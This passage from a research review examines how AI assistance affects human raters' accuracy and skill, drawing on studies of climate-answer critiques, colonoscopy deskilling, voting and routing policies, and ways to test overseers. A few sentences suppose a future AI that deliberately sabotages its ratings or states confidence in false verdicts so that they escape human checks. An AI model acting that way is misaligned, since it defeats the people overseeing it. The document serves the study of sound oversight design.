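lasting effect of the tool = (66 − 60) − (70 − 60) = −4 points

The group with the tool improved by six points, but its members would probably have improved by ten without it.

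A withdrawal test is the strictest test of lasting improvement, because raters can't raise their scores by copying suggestions once the tool is gone. But it doesn't measure how well they judged while they had the tool. A rater who judged well by using the tool's quotations to catch its mistakes may fall back to 60% without them. Another rater may have clicked "agree" all month and still score well without the tool, because she noticed which kinds of claim tend to be false.

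### Climate raters who had seen critiques before

The closest evidence on raters dates from autumn 2023. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (Bulian, Schäfer et al., 2024), people with a relevant education rated short AI-written answers to 300 questions about climate change. They scored eight qualities of each answer from 1 to 5 and, if a score was low, chose the problem from a list. GPT-4 helped them by writing a critique for each quality, and it supported its critiques of the content with quotations from Wikipedia.

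Three groups rated GPT-4's own answers. The first had never seen critiques, the second had seen them in earlier studies but worked without them this time, and the third had them on screen. The second group reported more problems than the first but fewer than the third, and the average scores mostly followed the same order.

| Quality of the answer | Never had critiques | Had critiques earlier | Has critiques now |
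|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.49 | 3.86 | 3.67 |
| Specificity | 4.41 | 3.43 | 3.13 |
| Completeness | 4.32 | 3.30 | 2.61 |
| Conveying uncertainty | 3.38 | 2.78 | 2.21 |
| Neutral tone | 4.35 | 3.24 | 3.26 |
| Correct language | 4.74 | 4.66 | 4.38 |
| Clarity | 4.57 | 4.63 | 4.34 |
| Style | 4.45 | 4.59 | 4.35 |

Bulian and colleagues conclude that raters learn from working with critiques and perform better even without them. In the table, these raters scored clarity and style slightly higher than raters who had never seen critiques, which is evidence against the simple alternative that they had become harsher about everything. The change was mainly in how they scored content and tone.

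But these ratings had no answer key, so raters who reported more problems were not necessarily more accurate. The models had been told to answer in three or four sentences, so a critic could nearly always ask for more detail. Raters with critiques chose "not enough detail" in 61% of their ratings of GPT-4's answers and complained of missing uncertainty in 77%. A rater who has read those complaints many times may start making them out of habit, and would then report more problems in new answers without reading them any more carefully.

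The researchers also wrote 30 answers that each contained a known problem. The majority of three raters found 23 of the problems with critiques and 18 without. Even if critiques never caused raters to miss a problem they would otherwise have found, the p-value for this difference would still be about 0.06. The test measured the benefit of critiques while raters had them. It did not include a separate group of raters who had seen critiques before, so it could not show whether the lasting change was an improvement.

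The groups may also have differed in other ways, since Bulian and colleagues do not report assigning raters to them at random. The raters who had seen critiques before had also done more rating, and that experience alone might have made them more critical. People who return for further studies may also be more diligent than those who don't. Separating these explanations would have required a group of raters with just as much experience but no critiques, and a test of everyone before the critiques began.

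### Explanations with and without a recommendation

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) studied incidental learning, which is what people pick up while trying to do something else. Participants saw pictures of two meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate. Each question had a known correct answer that depended on one fact, such as avocados being high in fat. Participants answered three questions about each of eight facts: one before any help, one with help, and one afterwards. The software randomly chose which kind of help came with each fact.

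In every experiment, people learned some facts with ordinary feedback. After answering, they found out whether they were right, either with or without the relevant fact. The AI help differed between experiments. In the first, 251 people saw an AI's recommendation and the fact before they answered. In the second, 268 people answered first, then saw both and could revise. In the third, 221 people saw only the fact and had to work out the answer from it.

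Gajos and Mamykina measured learning as a share of the improvement still possible, so someone who goes from 50% to 75% scores 0.5 for closing half of the gap to 100%. The last column of the table gives the learning score in the same experiment for facts where people found out only whether their answer was right.

| Help with the second question | Improvement with help | Improvement afterwards | Afterwards, right-or-wrong feedback only |
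|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommendation and explanation | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 |
| Own answer, then AI recommendation and explanation | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 |
| AI explanation only | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 |

People gave better answers while they had any of the three kinds of AI help, but only the explanation without a recommendation taught them more than right-or-wrong feedback did. A repeat of the third experiment with about 300 new people gave the same result.

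Cognitive forcing functions, such as having people answer before they see the AI's suggestion, can reduce over-reliance, but here answering first did not help people learn more. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that it may make people think harder about what they already know without making them absorb what the AI tells them. If so, a design could protect an organisation from some of the AI's errors without making its raters more skilled.

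Showing only the explanation is similar to showing evidence without a verdict, which helped Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers. A participant who read that avocados are high in fat still had to find the avocado in one of the meals. However, no single experiment compared the explanation alone with the explanation plus a recommendation. Most people in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers, while most in the third were paid workers. This difference is less likely to account for the results because the repeat used only volunteers. The screen design may also have affected the results, because green arrows pointed to the explanation in the third experiment and to the recommended answer in the others.

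Two bigger problems make it hard to apply the result to raters. The AI was always right, so nobody could learn to catch its mistakes. People also took the final test within minutes of seeing the fact, so the experiments didn't measure what they would remember after a week.

### Better practice and worse exams

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger trial, with nearly a thousand students in mathematics classes at a Turkish high school. One group practised with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which gave hints but did not directly reveal the answer, and a third practised without AI. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

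KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students with no AI, and those with GPT Tutor solved 127% more. Bastani and colleagues found that the GPT Base group scored 17% lower on the exam than the group without AI, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the group without AI.

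Both tools improved students' practice results, but GPT Base harmed their exam results, which a school that looked only at practice would have missed. GPT Tutor more than doubled the number of practice problems students solved and mostly avoided this harm, but it did not clearly improve their exam results. The researchers think students used GPT Base as a "crutch" and so did less of the work that would have taught them the topic.

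The GPT Base students learned less of a new topic than they would have by practising alone, but they had not necessarily become worse at mathematics. Similarly, new raters who train with AI assistance may never acquire the skill their employer expects them to have. Experienced raters may instead lose a skill they already have.

Showing people the solution doesn't always prevent learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), 274 people worked on mathematics problems. Those who received worked solutions from ChatGPT had an average learning gain of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those with no help. The results may differ from those for GPT Base because these people got fixed explanations, while GPT Base users could ask a chatbot for the next answer. Neither study tested this explanation, and the two also differed in their students,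 topics and tests.

### Endoscopists on days without AI

Evidence that experienced people may lose a skill comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

At the end of 2021, four centres in Poland introduced AI software that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopy, and then used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI from roughly the three months before the change and the three months after it. The detection rate fell from 28.4% in the 795 examinations before the change to 22.4% in the 648 after it. Each of the 19 doctors had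 performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A before-and-after comparison can't prove that AI caused the fall in detection rates, because other things changed during those months. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, and more of them were men. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that detection rates may vary with the season.

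The doctors also seem to have been busier after the software was introduced. The published counts include 795 eligible examinations before the change and 1,382 afterwards (648 without AI and 734 with it). The later total excludes the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived. Busier doctors may search less carefully, with or without AI. A comparison with similar centres that did not introduce the software could have shown how much the detection rate would have fallen anyway.

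Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They were still using the software on other days and may have got used to waiting for it to mark something. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, say that doctors with a reliable tool practise one part of the task less and may move their attention to other parts. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had meant the study to generate hypotheses and that the field now needed rigorous trials.

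Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) came closer to a withdrawal test in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

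| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that the less experienced doctors' results in the last phase were almost the same as in the first (an odds ratio of 1.03). Before adjustment, these doctors seemed to have kept more than half of their gain, but more patients in the last phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, and both changes make growths more likely to turn up. The experienced doctors' results did not change significantly either.

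Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' decline may have been temporary, and would have disappeared if they had stopped using AI altogether. That is possible, but the Norwegian results have other possible explanations. The experienced doctors found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and an average of about 17 months passed between their first and last phases. Practice might have improved their results, and a harmful effect of AI could have cancelled that improvement. Neither study had a group that worked without AI throughout.

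The two studies may not disagree. The odds ratio for experienced doctors was 0.69 in Poland and 0.93 in Norway, and the difference has a p-value of roughly 0.07, based on the published margins of error. The studies also counted different kinds of growth.

The Polish result raises a problem for experiments that test the same people with and without AI. If using AI makes them search less carefully on unaided items, their unaided score will be too low and the AI will look more helpful than it is. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility for trials of AI in colonoscopy. The concern also applies to Bowman and colleagues' study of chat assistants, which compared the same people with and without the model. Experimenters can check for this by including people who never use the AI.

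### When help teaches and when it replaces practice

People seem more likely to learn when the help leaves them something to work out. Gajos and Mamykina's participants learned when they had to apply a fact themselves, and the students in Turkey did worse in the exam after using a chatbot that would give them answers. But answering first was not enough in the nutrition experiments, where people who then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation learned nothing extra. Those who instead received ordinary feedback with the same kind of explanation did learn, scoring between 0.32 and 0.35 in all three experiments.

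Gajos and Mamykina think people may have given ordinary feedback more attention than the AI's recommendations because the feedback showed whether they had been right, while they had been told the recommendations might be wrong. Raters seldom find out whether their verdicts were right, because their employer usually doesn't know either. An employer that has correct answers for some items could tell raters how they did after they judge those items, and explain their mistakes.

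People may also learn more from help that applies to items they have not seen yet. Learning that avocados are high in fat helps them judge other meals that contain avocado, but a verdict that a museum opened in 1934 is of little use for judging a sentence about something else, even if the rater reads the verdict carefully. The climate critiques pointed to kinds of problem that can occur in any answer, such as a missing statement of uncertainty, which may be why raters kept reporting those problems without help. None of these studies tested this explanation by varying how general the help was.

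Only the climate raters in these studies were judging AI outputs, and their results are the hardest to interpret. The other participants were choosing meals, solving mathematics problems or searching video for growths. A rater who expects a tool to flag problems might stop looking for them, as the Polish doctors may have done. But searching video takes different skills from checking an argument, and those skills may fade at different rates.

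Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular work with the AI switched off. An employer could do the same with raters, using items that have known answers. This would show whether the raters' unaided accuracy was falling. To tell whether AI was responsible, the employer would also need to test raters who never used it. The sessions without AI would also give raters practice, so steady scores would not show that raters who used AI every day without such sessions would keep their skills.

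## Measuring an overseer's capability when suggestions vary in accuracy

The two raters in the running example both scored 70% with a tool that was right 80% of the time. Suppose an update lowers the tool's accuracy to 50%, and the raters respond to its suggestions as before. The copier still gets 80% of sentences right when the suggestion is right and 30% when it is wrong, so she now scores 55%, below the 60% she scores without the tool. The discriminating rater still gets 72.5% right when the suggestion is right and 60% when it is wrong, and now scores about 66%.

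If *a* is the accuracy of the suggestions, then:

assisted accuracy = *a* × *q*1 + (1 − *a*) × *q*0

| Accuracy of the tool | Copier | Discriminating rater |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 66% |
| 60% | 60% | 67.5% |
| 80% | 70% | 70% |
| 95% | 77.5% | 72% |

An employer would think the copier was the better overseer after testing both raters with the 95% accurate tool, but much worse after testing them with the 50% accurate one. An assisted score measures the rater and the tool together, so it is weak evidence of how the rater would do with another tool.

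Two equally accurate tools can also help the same rater by different amounts. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows that an ideal reasoner with an AI's help is at least as accurate as the reasoner or the AI alone, and more accurate than both unless the AI's evidence already contains everything the reasoner knows. A large gain doesn't prove that a rater uses the AI's evidence well. In the same paper's data, AI help raised accuracy by 21 points although workers gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight they should have.

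The table holds raters' habits constant when the tool changes. If raters notice that a new tool makes more errors, they may follow fewer of its suggestions, and the copier would then lose less than the table suggests. But Jones and colleagues' participants followed an always-wrong assistant less than an always-right one only when they learned the correct answers, which overseers seldom do. Raters' own skill also changes. Jain and colleagues found that an assistant's verdicts became harmful once the fact-checkers had practised.

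### Voting and shared errors

Many organisations have several people judge each item and take the majority answer, hoping that the others will outvote one person's mistake. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), this works only if each person is right more often than chance and their errors are not highly correlated. Both conditions can fail when people copy an AI's suggestions.

If three raters' errors are otherwise independent on the sentences the tool gets wrong, and each rater is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). Unaided raters are right on 60% of these sentences, so their majority is right on 64.8%. Copiers are right on 30%, so their majority is right on only 21.6%.

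Adding more copiers makes this worse. Each copier is right 80% of the time when the tool is right, so a panel of dozens would get nearly all of those sentences right. It would also get nearly all of the others wrong, so its verdicts would almost always match the tool's.

This can happen without raters talking to each other. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on forecasting, describes AI assistance as a new form of social influence because many people privately consult the same source.

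People working without AI assistance also make some of the same errors as AI models, at least partly because some items are hard for everyone. Shi and colleagues measured this overlap with a correlation that is 0 when errors are unrelated and 1 when both sides get exactly the same items wrong. It was 0.41 between human groups and a model, and 0.60 between the two models, Sonnet and Gemini. Someone who always picked the correct answer when either side had it would therefore have been right on 78% to 79% of items when choosing between a human group and a model, compared with 75% when choosing between the two models. On this evidence, an organisation that already has one model's verdict gains more from adding unaided people than from adding a second model.

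Assistance may remove the advantage of humans making different errors from the model. The published accuracies imply that the correlation between human groups' errors and Sonnet's was about 0.39 for unaided groups and 0.62 for groups with top-N assistance. For Gemini, it was about 0.41 for unaided groups and 0.68 for groups using delegation. The assisted groups' errors overlapped with the model's at least as much as the two models' errors overlapped with each other. Nobody has shown that the groups were randomly assigned, so some of the difference may come from who took part.

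AI help can also make people's errors less alike. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, people without AI were right 67.8% of the time individually and 70.5% by majority vote. People with AI help during the task were right 75.5% of the time individually and 82.6% by vote, so voting helped them more. People without AI were probably failing on the same misleading cases, which a vote can't correct. If the AI is right on those cases and some people accept its advice, their votes can change the result. Whether assistance makes a vote less accurate therefore depends on whether the AI's errors replace varied human errors or shared ones.

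### A test that does not depend on one tool

An employer who wants to measure raters, and not just the current tool, has to control how accurate the suggestions are. The employer can prepare a right and a wrong suggestion for every item and randomly choose which one each rater sees. For comparison, some randomly chosen raters should judge the same items without suggestions.

It helps to have two assisted groups, one with suggestions that are right 80% of the time and another with suggestions that are right 50% of the time. If *q*1 and *q*0 are about the same in both groups, the employer can use the formula above to estimate scores with other tools. If either value differs between the groups, raters are adjusting to the tool, and the employer should test them with suggestions as accurate as those it expects in practice.

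The employer should also separate the results for faulty chatbot answers from those for sound ones. A rater who follows a wrong suggestion misses an error if the answer is faulty and raises a false alarm if it is sound. A single score for wrong suggestions would combine these two mistakes, so the employer should compare the rate of each with the unaided group's.

Raters' time matters because the employer could use it differently. If a rater with the tool takes three times as long per item, the fair comparison is with a vote of three unaided raters. Shi and colleagues found that taking much longer did not consistently make people more accurate.

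Panels must be the same size when their majority votes are compared, because a larger panel can be more accurate even if its members are no better. If raters are each right 60% of the time and err independently, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time and a majority of seven is right 71.0% of the time. At one stage, Shi and colleagues had about seven unaided answers to each factual search question but only about three assisted ones, because older data had been included in the unaided group by mistake. This made assistance look worse than it was, so they removed the extra answers.

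Finally, everyone should take a withdrawal test on new items, including the raters who never had the tool.

### How many errors a test needs

Good tools are hard to test because they make few errors. If a tool is right 95% of the time, 200 items contain about 10 wrong suggestions. The standard error of a rater's score on those 10 is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 10) = 0.158

That is nearly 16 percentage points, so the 95% range is roughly 30 points either side of her score. The employer couldn't tell the copier, who gets 30% of these items right, from a rater who gets 60%. Detecting that difference reliably (with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level) takes about 42 wrong suggestions per rater. If 95% of suggestions are correct, each rater would have to judge about 840 items to see that many wrong ones.

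A group's capability is easier to measure than one person's. Suppose 20 raters each judge 200 items, 10 of which come with wrong suggestions, and no two raters see the same errors. The group's score is then based on 200 errors and has a standard error of about 3.5 points, or somewhat more if the raters differ a lot. If all 20 raters saw the same 10 errors, there would still be 200 answers, but they would show only how people handle those 10 errors, which may be unusual.

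The employer can also plant errors. If 40 of the 200 suggestions are wrong, the standard error of one rater's score on those 40 falls to about 8 points. But the tool is then right only 80% of the time, and raters who notice may trust it less than they would at work and may start looking for planted errors. Beck and colleagues found no clear effect of making the first three suggestions wrong, though their annotators received no feedback and saw only ten items. The safest approach is to keep the planted share low and spread different errors across many raters.

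The type of error matters at least as much. A program can easily insert errors by swapping digits or changing names at random, but a careful reader can often spot them. A tool's real errors tend to be plausible by the tool's own criteria, and they may come with a persuasive explanation. Beck and colleagues' annotators caught most slips such as swapped digits, but fewer than a third of the errors that took knowledge of the reporting rules to spot. A rater who catches nearly all the random errors in a test may therefore still miss most of the persuasive ones.

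*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) is one source of more realistic errors. It contains questions in medicine, surgery, law, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, with long worked answers. Experts confirmed the correct answers and, in most of the flawed ones, marked where the reasoning fails or described how it fails. After they set aside unclear items, 2,432 remained.

The science set is especially useful because, for each of 191 graduate-level questions, it pairs a correct answer with one that an expert deliberately wrote with a flawed argument. An experimenter could present these as an assistant's reasoning and randomly choose which version each rater sees.

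The marked errors also let an experimenter ask raters what is wrong with an answer, as well as whether it is wrong. Raters can be good at spotting a wrong answer but worse at explaining the error. In one coding task, programmers judged well whether an argument correctly assessed a piece of code, with an F1 score of 0.89, but when an argument was wrong, their explanation matched the experts' only 60% of the time. In a harder version, where the arguments reached the right verdict about the code for the wrong reasons, the programmers' explanations matched the experts' 26% of the time, and the best AI model's matched 40%. These match rates may understate the programmers' ability, because experts often describe the same problem differently and an AI model decided which descriptions matched.

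Recchia and colleagues built the collection to help others test oversight methods, and have not used it to show that any method works on human raters. They also warn that deliberately introduced flaws are partly artificial and may differ from a deceptive model's errors. The medical set avoids the artificiality because all its errors are a model's own mistakes.

### Improving the help or choosing who judges

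Researchers disagree about how best to use overseers whose accuracy varies in these ways. Jain and colleagues want to improve the assistance, for example by showing evidence without a verdict. They expect people to remain necessary even if AI raters become better on average, because AI systems may keep unexpected weaknesses and a future AI might deliberately sabotage its ratings. People's values also change, and only people can say what they now want.

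Another approach is to route each item to whoever is more likely to judge it correctly. Jain and colleagues did this by giving people only the sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. Overall accuracy was then higher than the AI's own, even when the raters had no assistance. They chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so it might work slightly less well on new ones, but a range of cut-offs below 74% also did better than the AI alone.

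Routing does not correct the AI's confident mistakes, because people never see them. The AI was wrong on about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, and only about 111 of these were among the 280 that people judged. Better raters or tools could not have caught the rest, which were more than half of its errors.

Shi and colleagues had much less success with routing. They tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and pairing of people with models, and for each one they used the routing rule that scored best on the test items. Even so, routing scored on average 0.3 points lower than using the better of the two sources for every item. Perfect routing would have gained more than ten points.

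The routing rules failed because confidence was a weak guide to who was right. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 73% of the time. The figure was 68% for Gemini and 64% for agreement among human raters, compared with 50% for guessing. Jain and colleagues had an advantage because they asked their AI for 50 verdicts on each sentence and worked on a single task. Shi and colleagues used at most five answers per item and applied one fitted rule to eight very different sets of items.

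Routing also did not undo the harm associated with assistance. After routing, the combined system was still 7.2 points less accurate on Sonnet's errors with top-N assistance than with unaided raters. On deception tasks, two quite different routing methods missed many of the same useful human corrections. One routed items by how consistently the model answered, and the other had an AI read each item and decide who should judge it.

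A simple vote requires no measure of confidence, but it can be less accurate than the tool alone. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, a human and an AI answer independently, and their answer is accepted if they agree. Suppose the fact-checker and the 80% tool do this, and a second unaided fact-checker decides when they disagree. The first fact-checker and the tool agree on 56 sentences out of 100 and are right on 48 of those. The second fact-checker gets 60% of the other 44 right, which brings the total to 74.4%. This is more accurate than either fact-checker alone, but less accurate than the tool's 80%.

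### Predicting policies that nobody has tested

The third approach lets the AI decide the cases it is confident about and gives people the rest, with or without its help. This is a form of routing, but *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) also accounts for how people change their behaviour when the policy changes.

In one experiment, people on Prolific classified statements based on Wikipedia as true or false. GPT-4o, without internet access, supplied a probability that each statement was true. The researchers calibrated these probabilities so that about 70% of the statements marked "70%" were true. Participants could search online, earned 35 cents for each right answer and learned the correct answer after each statement.

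The method uses a curve, *V*(*x*), which gives the share of statements people classify correctly after seeing the AI's probability *x* that a statement is true. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the curve from 1,501 people who judged 30 statements each. If the AI decides a case alone, its accuracy is *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger, so the designer can compare that accuracy with *V*(*x*) at every level of confidence.

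When the AI's probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, 12 points better than chance. When it was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had followed the AI. The best policy on this curve is to automate those confident cases and show people the AI's probability on the rest.

The curve also predicts the results of policies that hide some of the AI's information. Suppose people learn only which of three groups a statement belongs to. Statements in the lowest group have an average probability of 24% of being true, so the method predicts that people will be right *V*(0.24) = 73% of the time on these statements. Doing the same for the other groups and averaging gives 73.2% overall.

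This works only if people's accuracy depends on the AI's average probability and not on the individual probabilities that make it up. An average of 50% could come from statements the AI can't decide, or from an equal mix of statements it is sure are true and statements it is sure are false. People who knew everything the AI knew would do far better on the mix than on the undecided statements. In this experiment, people's unaided judgements had little in common with the AI's, which made the assumption more reasonable.

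Agarwal and colleagues then tested five policies on new participants, who each judged eight statements under every policy.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People see one of three averages | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people judge the rest alone | 74.8% | 74.7% |
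| AI decides confident cases, people see its probability on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The 73.5% is the first group of participants' actual score. All five figures are within 1.6 points of the results, although together the differences are larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.01). The method underestimated how well people do alone, probably because the cases on which the AI is confident are also slightly easier for people.

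Showing people the AI's probability raised their accuracy by 3.5 points without automation, but added only 0.2 points with automation, which was not statistically significant. The gain shrank because the remaining cases were those where the AI was unsure, and people gain little from hearing that a statement is 55% likely to be true. People were still useful, because the best policy was 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone (73.3%).

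The August 2026 version of the paper also estimates accuracy with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from the old curve, without new participants. With web search, Sol alone classified 86.4% of a sample of statements correctly. If people made every decision after seeing Sol's probabilities, predicted accuracy would fall to 83.0%. Under the best policy, people would judge 13.9% of the statements, and predicted accuracy would be 86.7%. These estimates assume that people would treat a probability from Sol as they treated one from GPT-4o.

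### When the assistant's errors are the thing to catch

The finding that assistance adds almost nothing is about average accuracy with a calibrated AI. Catching the AI's errors is a different problem, because nobody checks the cases the AI decides alone. In the estimate for Sol, people would judge only the statements to which it gave a probability between 33% and 69%. Given those limits, about half to two-thirds of Sol's errors would be on statements that nobody checked. Some of these would be mistakes in the answer key, since a check of 20 of Sol's apparent errors found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels.

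Whether that matters depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Take 100 statements that the AI is 95% sure are true. Automation accepts all of them and gets 95 right. Suppose a person would catch 3 of the 5 false statements but wrongly reject 10 of the 95 true ones, which leaves 88 right. Automation is more accurate, but the person's check reduces total harm if missing a false statement does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as rejecting a true one. Agarwal and colleagues' method can handle goals that weight errors by harm if the designer measures how people's performance on those goals varies with *x*, but the published comparison of five policies uses only accuracy.

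The assumption that the AI is calibrated is harder to keep. A designer can calibrate an AI on cases with known answers, and recalibrate it if the cases change slowly. But this doesn't protect against an AI that starts making confident mistakes on a new kind of case, or that deliberately expresses confidence in a false verdict. The system would then automate the cases that most needed checking. Shi and colleagues likewise want researchers to test oversight methods on confidently wrong answers, which routing may keep people from seeing.

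The type of help matters too. Agarwal and colleagues' participants saw a probability and had to find evidence themselves. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers saw quotations selected by the AI, which could be useful even when the AI's verdict was uncertain or wrong. People learn very little from a probability near 50%, but a good quotation may be enough to decide the case, so the two studies don't conflict. Agarwal and colleagues leave explanations and open-ended conversation with an AI for future research.

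An organisation that automates the cases where the AI's confidence is high could have people check a random sample without seeing the AI's verdicts. But the checkers would need to be much better than the fact-checker in the running example. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a sample of 200 contains about 10 errors. Someone who is right 60% of the time would disagree with the AI on about 6 of these errors and 76 of its right verdicts, and an expert would have to go through all 82 disagreements to find the 6 errors.
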